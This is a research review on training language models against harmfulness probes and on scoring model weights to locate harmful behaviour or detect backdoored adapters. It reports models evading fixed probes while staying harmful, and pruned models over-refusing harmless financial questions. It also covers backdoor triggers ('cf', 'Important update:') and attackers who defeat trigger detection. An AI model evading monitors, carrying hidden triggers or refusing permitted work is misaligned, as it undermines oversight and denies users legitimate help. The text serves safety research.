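A score is most likely to lose its meaning when developers use it as a training target. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* tests this kind of training on chat models that lacked refusal training or had their refusal mechanism removed. It compares probes that stay fixed during training with probes retrained at every step, either from their current weights or from scratch.

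*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a similar experiment in more detail. At each step, the model writes answers, and a probe gives every token a score *z*, which is positive for harmful text. The training then adjusts the model to reduce the average of

max(0, 1 + *z*)

together with a penalty for changing its behaviour on harmless prompts. The loss is zero once every token scores −1 or lower.

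A model can reach zero loss through the kind of shift described earlier, which lowers every score by 4 and so takes harmful texts from 3 to −1. Its answers are still harmful and still score higher than harmless ones. If the researchers retrain the probe, its cut-off moves down too, so the harmful answers score above it again and the loss is no longer zero.

The fixed probes failed in a similar way. Their loss fell to zero, but a separate evaluator still graded the harmfulness of the answers above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 in every model. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* attributes this to activations that moved across the probe's fixed boundary while the harmful feature remained readable. Retraining the probes during training substantially reduced harmful answers, with little loss of general ability. If a fixed probe detects no harm after such training, that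 is therefore not evidence that the model has become safer.

Retrained probes can still reward unintended behaviour. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, explicit refusals made up at most 1 per cent of the selected models' answers to harmful requests. One model answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Many other answers, especially from the Mistral model, were incoherent. These answers are less harmful, but the probe can't distinguish a model that recognises danger from one that becomes incoherent on dangerous subjects.

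The improvement was at least hard to undo by one common method, which tries to remove refusal directions from the model. This changed the harmfulness grade by only −0.03 to +0.07 in the models trained with updated probes, but raised it from 0.09 to 0.76 in the ordinary Llama 3 8B. The result is evidence about how easily the models' behaviour can be changed as well as how they behave now, though only for one type of attack.

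*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* concludes that developers can train against a probe and still monitor the model. After such training, new linear probes still separated harmful from harmless texts with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, close to the 0.88 and 0.89 of the original models. The test used stored answers from BeaverTails, not the trained models' own answers, so it shows that the models still process harmful and harmless texts differently. It is weaker evidence that a probe would detect a harmful answer that the model had learned to produce despite the training.

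The training method may also affect how much accuracy a probe loses. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) tested two methods that use toxicity probes. In the first, a probe chose the better of two answers for the model to learn from. Probes stayed accurate on held-out data, more so than when a text classifier made the choice. In the second, the model learned to imitate toxic text with the probe's score added as a penalty, and it partly evaded the probe. Retrained probes regained high accuracy in both cases, so developers who train against a probe need fresh labelled examples to retrain it and a separate check of the model's answers.

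## Whether scores computed from weights identify harmful behaviour

Researchers compute parameter scores from a model's weights to find out which parts of the model produce dangerous answers, or whether a modified model from the internet is safe to run. A weight may score high because it helps the model write dangerous answers, because it helps with any answer in the same style, or because of how the model was trained.

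### Signed importance scores

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, score every weight by its contribution to harmful answers. For a request and a harmful answer to it, the loss is

*L* = −log *p*(answer | request)

which is low when the model gives the answer a high probability. The gradient ∂*L*/∂*W* is the rate at which the loss changes as a weight *W* increases. The signed importance score is

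*I* = *W* × ∂*L*/∂*W*

If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2, the score is their product, −0.1. Setting the weight to zero lowers it by 0.5, so the loss should rise by 0.1 (−0.5 × −0.2), which would make the harmful answer about 10 per cent less probable. A negative score therefore marks a weight that helps produce the answer, and a positive score marks one that makes it less likely. One calculation scores every weight, whereas removing billions of weights one at a time would take billions of runs.

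The estimate is called first-order because it assumes that the gradient stays at −0.2 all the way from 0.5 down to 0. If the gradient instead changes at a steady rate *c*, the loss rises by

−*W* × ∂*L*/∂*W* + ½ *cW*²

which is 0.1 + 0.125*c* in this example. With *c* at −0.8, pruning the weight would not change the loss at all. The opposite error is also possible. If the gradient were 0 and *c* were 2, the score would be 0, but pruning would raise the loss by 0.25.

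Scoring weights one at a time can also miss their combined effect. Suppose the loss is max(0, 1 − *u* − *v*) and the weights *u* and *v* are both 1. Either weight alone keeps the loss at 0, so both have a gradient and a score of 0. Pruning one leaves the loss at 0, but pruning both raises it to 1. A signed importance score is therefore only a prediction of what pruning will do, and researchers have to prune the weights to test it.

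### Expected Safety Impact

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, start from the safety of the answers a model actually gives. Let *S* be the average probability, according to a judge model, that its answers to harmful requests are safe. The Expected Safety Impact (ESI) of a weight is

ESI = |*σ* × ∂*S*/∂*W*|

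where *σ* is a standard deviation that estimates how much the weight would typically vary, for instance during further training. *S* has no usable gradient at first, because a small change to a weight either leaves the chosen words as they are or abruptly switches one. Qi and colleagues therefore replace each chosen token with a weighted mixture of all possible tokens, which changes smoothly, and pass the mixture to the judge.

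The signed importance score estimates the effect of removing a weight, and ESI estimates the effect of a typical change to it. For example, if a weight is 0.001, its *σ* is 0.02 and the gradient of *S* is 3, its ESI is 0.06. Multiplying the gradient by the weight gives only 0.003, because removing such a small weight hardly changes the model. ESI has no sign, so it can't distinguish weights that support safe answers from weights that undermine them.

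To test ESI, Qi and colleagues added random noise to the 1 per cent of weights with the highest scores and measured how often attacks succeeded. They did the same with randomly chosen weights and with weights chosen by several older scores. In three of the four models below, the most effective of these was SNIP, an unsigned relative of the signed importance score. The table gives success rates on HarmBench, which played no part in computing ESI:

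| Model | No noise | Random weights | SNIP | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15.3% | 15.6% | 37.6% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 16.2% | 16.9% | 42.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 3.2% | 3.5% | 9.8% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, no chat training | 55.1% | 55.1% | 56.0% | 78.5% |

This is causal evidence that the chosen weights affect safety. An attack counts as successful only if the answer is harmful, so a model that had only become incoherent would not produce these rises. Qi and colleagues also used different judges to compute ESI (Llama Guard 3) and to grade the attacks (GPT-4o), so a quirk of one judge is unlikely to explain the result.

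The comparison with SNIP is less conclusive because SNIP estimates the effect of setting weights to zero, but the test added noise. The formula also doesn't exclude weights that matter for many abilities besides safety. And since a refusal counts as a safe answer, a weight could have a high ESI because it supports refusal, even if it plays no part in how the model represents harm.

### Pruning the weights behind harmful answers

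Orgad and colleagues tried to exclude such general-purpose weights. They disabled a model's refusals, collected its answers to 412 AdvBench requests, and computed signed importance scores on those answers. They also scored every weight on 412 harmless Alpaca examples, ignoring the sign. They then pruned the weights that contributed most to the harmful answers, except those that were also important for the harmless examples. They chose the cut-offs that best preserved factual accuracy while nearly eliminating harmful answers to 100 further AdvBench requests.

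The method worked better when they computed the scores without the chat template. They suspect that with the template, the scores pick out weights that process its markers, in which case the scores would reflect a surface feature of the prompt.

The pruned weights made up about 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of each model, or 40,000 to 80,000 of the weights in a model with 8 billion. The table shows the effects on two of the three main models. The harm grade runs from 0 to 1 and is high for answers that are both willing and specific. For the harm grade and the questions about harm, the researchers prevented the models from refusing immediately.

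| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After | Qwen2.5 14B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm grade of answers | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Factual questions answered correctly | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |
| Reasoning and language tasks | 63% | 58% | 66% | 62% |
| Harmful requests identified as harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests identified as harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
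| Quality of explanations of harm (1–5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmless financial questions refused | 2.3% | 70.1% | 0% | 1.4% |

#### Causal evidence

The drop in the harm grade is causal evidence that harmful answers depend on the pruned weights, and two controls strengthen it. In the first, Orgad and colleagues pruned random weights that matched the top-ranked weights in size and in number within each part of the model. Harmful answers and general abilities stayed the same. In the second, they spared the top-ranked weights and pruned an equal number ranked just below them. This also reduced harmful answers, but by less, and the difference was larger in the Qwen models and under stronger attacks. The ranking is therefore informative, but no sharp boundary separates the weights that support harmful answers from the rest.

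Pruning has less effect on unfamiliar requests. With refusals disabled and the strongest combination of attacks, it could lower Llama's harm grade on AdvBench from 0.79 to about 0.14 while reducing factual accuracy by no more than five points. Under the same kind of attack on HEx-PHI, a collection not used to choose the weights, the grade fell only from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen2.5 32B still scored 0.46. Across five other types of attack, pruning reduced the harm grade by 32 to more than 99 per cent.

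#### Convergent evidence

Next, the researchers chose weights using only one type of harm, such as malware, and tested the pruned model on another, such as hate speech. They removed requests that belonged to both types. Pruning for one type substantially reduced harmful answers of nearly every other type. The sets of weights chosen for different types also overlapped considerably with each other, but hardly at all with the set chosen for answering trivia questions.

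This is convergent evidence that the types of harm depend on shared weights. It is stronger than the agreement among the 55 probes because the researchers measured behaviour and took the test requests from a different collection. But all the harmful answers used for scoring came from AdvBench requests and from the same model, so the weights could partly support the format of those answers. The trivia comparison doesn't rule this out, since trivia answers are usually short facts and harmful answers are often lists of steps. Harmless instructions in the same format, such as how to bake bread or repair a bicycle, would be a better comparison.

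#### Discriminant evidence

General abilities declined only slightly, apart from a larger drop in following instructions, so the pruned weights are fairly specific. To check whether the method would isolate any ability it was applied to, Orgad and colleagues tried to prune factual knowledge in the same way. Harmful answers declined roughly in proportion to factual accuracy, so the method doesn't guarantee a clean separation. However, factual knowledge is very broad, and harmful answers need facts too. A narrow, harmless ability such as writing recipes would have been a stricter control.

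The pruned models could still identify harmful requests and explain the danger, which fits the earlier evidence that a model can recognise harm without acting on it. But the pruned Llama called 32 per cent of harmless requests harmful, up from 2 per cent, so pruning impaired its ability to detect harm. The sets of weights chosen for writing harmful answers, refusing, explaining harm and detecting it were largely distinct, and no two sets shared more than 3.3 per cent of their combined weights. Refusal depended on five to seven consecutive layers, while no quarter of a model's layers accounted for its harmful answers.

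The financial questions are the clearest evidence that the scores do not measure harm alone. All of them were harmless, yet the pruned Llama refused 70.1 per cent. The Qwen models usually still answered, but Qwen2.5 14B began 73 per cent of its answers with an apology, which it had never done before. Orgad and colleagues say this happens because ordinary financial advice is close to subjects that models learn to refuse, such as insider trading. If so, the scores partly measure how close a subject is to those refused in training, as well as how dangerous the answer is.

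Results from models at different stages of training support this interpretation. In the OLMo 3 7B series, the researchers disabled refusals and limited the loss of factual accuracy from pruning to ten points. Pruning reduced the harm grade by 38.5 per cent in the version that had completed supervised fine-tuning, and by 94.1 per cent in the version from the next stage, which trains the model to prefer some answers to others. Without pruning, the two versions' answers were about equally harmful (0.60 and 0.64). Safety training may therefore produce the easily separated set of weights, and a model without such a set isn't necessarily less harmful.

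The harmful-answer weights also don't cover every kind of harmful behaviour. Training on a narrow set of bad advice can make a model misaligned on unrelated questions, and pruning these weights beforehand only occasionally prevented this. Pruning weights chosen for that purpose worked much better.

#### Recovery and the limits of necessity

Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the pruned models' ability to give harmful answers, so pruning had not erased the knowledge behind them. The recovery was partial, because some answers looked like harmful instructions but lacked usable detail. A judge graded the answers from 1 to 10 for their usefulness to a malicious user. The median grade for unpruned models after the same fine-tuning was 9, while more of the pruned models' answers received grades of 4 or lower. Like the Latent Vulnerability Score, this result concerns how easily a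 model's behaviour can change.

Orgad and colleagues describe the pruned weights as necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient. Removing them greatly reduces the behaviour, but a model with every other weight set to zero couldn't produce language at all. Necessity also doesn't reveal what the weights are for. A radio stops when someone removes its fuse, although the fuse has nothing to do with music. The weights are necessary only in the model as it stands, because the pruned model regained much of the ability after a little training.

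### Testing a claim about location

Researchers also make the stronger claim that a behaviour is located in particular parts of a model, often in its neurons, which are units inside a layer that each have their own group of weights. In 2024, Chen and colleagues reported that intervening on about 5 per cent of a model's neurons could restore 90 per cent of its safety behaviour, and that repeated trials found much the same "safety neurons". These neurons overlapped significantly with those for helpfulness, but the two groups had different activation patterns.

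Stability across repeated runs is evidence of reliability, but how strong that evidence is depends on what changes between the runs. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. Two sets of 100 neurons that share 50 have an index of 50/150, or 0.33. *NeST* (2026), which selects safety neurons with a probe, reports overlaps above 90 per cent for most models when the harmful dataset changes, and of 90.5 and 87.6 per cent for Llama models when only the random seed changes. But the harmless prompts stayed the same, so neurons that respond to some feature of those prompts would also be selected repeatedly. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) makes a broader comparison by applying four selection methods to several datasets, some covering many types of harm and others only one. It also measures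 the overlap after removing weights needed for general usefulness.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, show that neurons can predict a behaviour well without being the only place the behaviour is located. They re-examined a claim that a few neurons detect and control hallucination, meaning false answers that a model presents as fact. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 neurons, they trained probes with a penalty that sets most of their weights to exactly zero. The probes kept four to ten neurons per dataset. In the main runs, the probes distinguished hallucinated from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.811 on general trivia, 0.974 on biomedical questions and 0.628 on questions from web searches.

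The difficulty is that many neurons carry nearly the same information. If two neurons always have almost equal activations, a probe with this penalty tends to keep one and discard the other, and a small change in the data can reverse the choice. Cavus and colleagues therefore applied five checks:

| Check | Warning sign | Result in Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with neurons that the probe discarded | Above 0.7 for more than 30% of chosen neurons | Above 0.7 for 19 of 22 |
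| Selection from resampled data | Jaccard index below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Selection by a probe that shares weight among similar neurons | Less than 50% overlap | 0 to 25% |
| Silencing the chosen neurons | Random neurons have the same effect | Accuracy 47.2%, against 48.2% for random neurons and 49.6% normally |
| Selection from other datasets | Jaccard index near zero | 0 to 0.29 |

The first three results are strong evidence against a unique location, but the comparison between datasets is mixed. No neuron appeared in all three sets, but the trivia and biomedical sets shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance. A probe trained on trivia also reached an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedical questions. The model therefore seems to have some general signal of hallucination, spread over many interchangeable neurons.

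The silencing experiment is weak evidence of a causal effect, though Cavus and colleagues interpret it as confirming one. Silencing random neurons lowered accuracy more than half as much as silencing the chosen neurons, and the reported significance test compared silencing the chosen neurons with no intervention, not with silencing random ones. Silencing neurons that cause hallucination should also raise accuracy, but here accuracy fell, possibly because the selection included every neuron the probe used, some of which may signal correct answers.

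The same checks would help with pruned weights. A researcher could repeat the selection on resampled harmful answers, then prune weights that closely resemble the chosen ones but were not selected. In a related example, Orgad and colleagues pruned refusal in two ways that had similar effects on behaviour, although the two sets of weights overlapped by only 0.02 per cent in Llama. One set was about 2,600 times as large as the other, so the low overlap does not show that refusal has two separate locations. If the figure is a Jaccard index, its maximum possible value was about 0.04 per cent, and 0.02 per cent would mean that the larger set contained about half of the smaller one.

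### Detecting backdoored adapters

Other parameter scores describe a whole model or a whole modification. People often share modifications as LoRA adapters, small files of weight changes that a user adds to an existing model. An adapter can contain a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Someone who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find the backdoor by testing the model, so a score that can be computed without running the model is attractive.

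Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, compute such a score from the singular values of an adapter's weight changes (*σ*₁, *σ*₂ and so on), which measure how strong the change is along separate directions. One of the statistics is the share of the strongest direction,

*E* = *σ*₁ / (*σ*₁ + *σ*₂ + …)

*E* is 0.8 if the singular values are 8, 1 and 1, and 0.4 if they are 4, 3 and 3. The researchers expected backdoors to have a high *E*, because a simple rule that links a trigger to a response needs few directions. They computed *E* and four other statistics for each of four attention matrices in one layer and trained a logistic classifier on the resulting 20 numbers.

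For each of three model families, the classifier was trained on 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters. It then correctly classified every adapter in a separate set of 50 harmless and 50 backdoored ones. The most informative statistic differed between families, so the classifier had to be trained separately for each.

The perfect result applies to a narrow range of backdoors. The training and test adapters used the same two triggers, the token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", and the same proportions of poisoned training data, from 1 to 5 per cent. The classifier may have learned features specific to backdoors made this way. Testing it on a new trigger, a new hidden response and a different way of inserting the backdoor would show how far it generalises. Even for adapters like these, the false-alarm rate could still be nearly 6 per cent, because only 50 harmless adapters were tested,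 none of which raised a false alarm.

Having a backdoor is also different from being harmful. An adapter that switches to French after a code word has a trigger and a simple response, so it might produce the same pattern of singular values, while one that openly gives dangerous advice on every subject has no trigger and might not. Researchers could use both kinds of adapter to test whether a score distinguishes harmful behaviour from backdoors.

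In another experiment in the paper, the researchers looked for the content of the backdoor in the weights. They translated the strongest direction of change in one Llama matrix into the tokens it promotes, and checked the top 20 for tokens related to "HACK", part of the hidden response. A rank of 21 meant that none appeared. The average rank was 21 for harmless adapters, 20.35 with 1 per cent poisoned data, 9.59 with 3 per cent and 4.75 with 5 per cent. The weak backdoor produced by 1 per cent poisoning was therefore almost unreadable by this method, even though the classifier detected it.

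Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovers part of the trigger itself by ranking the whole vocabulary using only the weights. The top-ranked token is one of the tokens in the trigger. Khilar fixed the rule before testing it on newly designed triggers, which makes it less likely that the rule only fits known examples. But attackers who adapted to the method reduced its success to 0 of 16 models without weakening the backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt, so their results don't show whether their classifier would withstand a similar attempt.

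### A detector trained on harmless proxies

Researchers sometimes can't train a detector on the harmful models themselves. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, addresses adapters that make image generators produce child sexual abuse material. Creating such adapters or inspecting their output would be unacceptable and may be illegal, so the researchers trained harmless adapters on synthetic faces of children, youths and adults, and tested whether they could use the weights to determine the age of the people depicted.

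The score depends on the direction of the strongest change in each matrix but not on the size of that change. In a simplified model, an adapter detects a cue in its input and adds a fixed direction to the image generator's internal state. This direction should represent the subject, and scaling the adapter up or down would not alter it. A classifier using these directions distinguished the three age groups with an AUROC of 0.993.

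To test whether the directions also carry information about training settings, Africa and colleagues randomly varied the adapters' size, learning rate and training algorithm, then tried to predict these settings from the same directions. The AUROCs were 0.51, 0.55 and 0.43, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. This is good discriminant evidence that the score reflects what an adapter learned rather than how it was trained.

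They also tested whether the score identified the source of the images. A detector trained on adapters for birds from one photograph collection recognised adapters for birds from another with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.85, depending on which collection was used for training. Training on both collections raised the AUROC to 0.957. The score therefore contains information about the subject, but the source accounts for part of its accuracy.

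A useful detector must also avoid flagging unrelated adapters. The age detector gave no confident verdict on any of 627 adapters for birds, scenes, textures and other subjects. It also gave none on 100 adapters trained on ordinary people, which the researchers regard as a success because those adapters had no age labels. But people in photographs have an apparent age even without a label, so the result could also mean that the detector works mainly on faces from its own training collection. In that case, it would miss harmful adapters made from other images.

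When a trigger concealed the age group, the AUROC was 0.83. The paper compares this with a chance level of 0.33, but guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the margin over chance is smaller than the paper's comparison suggests. Adapters with triggers were also perfectly distinguishable from those without, but the two groups were trained with different procedures, and the separation could reflect that difference rather than the triggers.

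The detector measures the apparent age of an adapter's subjects, which isn't harmful in itself. An adapter trained on a family's holiday photographs could receive a high score. The tests never included the harmful combination of children and sexual content, so there is no evidence yet of how well the score finds harmful adapters. The score could still help investigators decide which adapters to examine first.

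### Language models that read weights as text

In early November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read the weights of a small neural network as plain numbers and tell what the network had learned to do. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, a working note from the Alan Turing Institute, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with networks that play simple video games. Astra named the right game in all 12 cases, and its performance fell to chance when they shuffled the weights.

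Most of the information came from the first layer, whose weights form a rough map of where objects appear on the screen. In a new network that played Whac-A-Mole, Astra found the nine holes and named the game, but it wrongly concluded that the player collects a mole by stepping on it. The player has to stand still to hit the mole.

Goworek and colleagues then tested whether Astra could find a harmful language model without running it or using any code. In each case, they gave Astra the weights of two models or adapters and told it that one was poisoned or malicious. The last column gives the probability of doing at least as well by guessing, treating every run as independent:

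| Task | Correct | Probability by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Model poisoned by later fine-tuning | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Adapter that lies or runs a scam | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Adapter with a backdoor, high reasoning effort | 13 of 32 | 89% |
| Adapter with a backdoor, extra-high reasoning effort | 17 of 32 | 43% |

Only the first and third results are clearly better than guessing, and the runs were not really independent. Every run of the first task used the same kind of poisoned model. The third task used only two malicious and two harmless adapters, so an incidental difference between them could repeatedly produce the right answer. Astra never identified a trigger or described what a malicious model would do.

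In the first task, the poisoned model wrote gibberish whenever its input contained a certain keyword. Astra's explanations instead identified the trigger as a few special tokens that rarely occur in normal text, because their weights showed signs of training in the poisoned model but not in the clean one. According to Goworek and colleagues, these signs probably appeared because the gibberish used for poisoning contained tokens from the whole vocabulary. Astra's correct verdict therefore seems to have rested on a trace of the training data. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, also succeeded in 23 of the 28 runs it finished, as one might expect if the clue was easy to find.

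Researchers could test this explanation by training a third model on harmless documents that contain the same rare tokens. If Astra also classified that model as poisoned, its classification would depend on unusual training data and not on harmful behaviour. Researchers could also include pairs in which neither model is poisoned, since an auditor of a real model doesn't know in advance whether it is poisoned.
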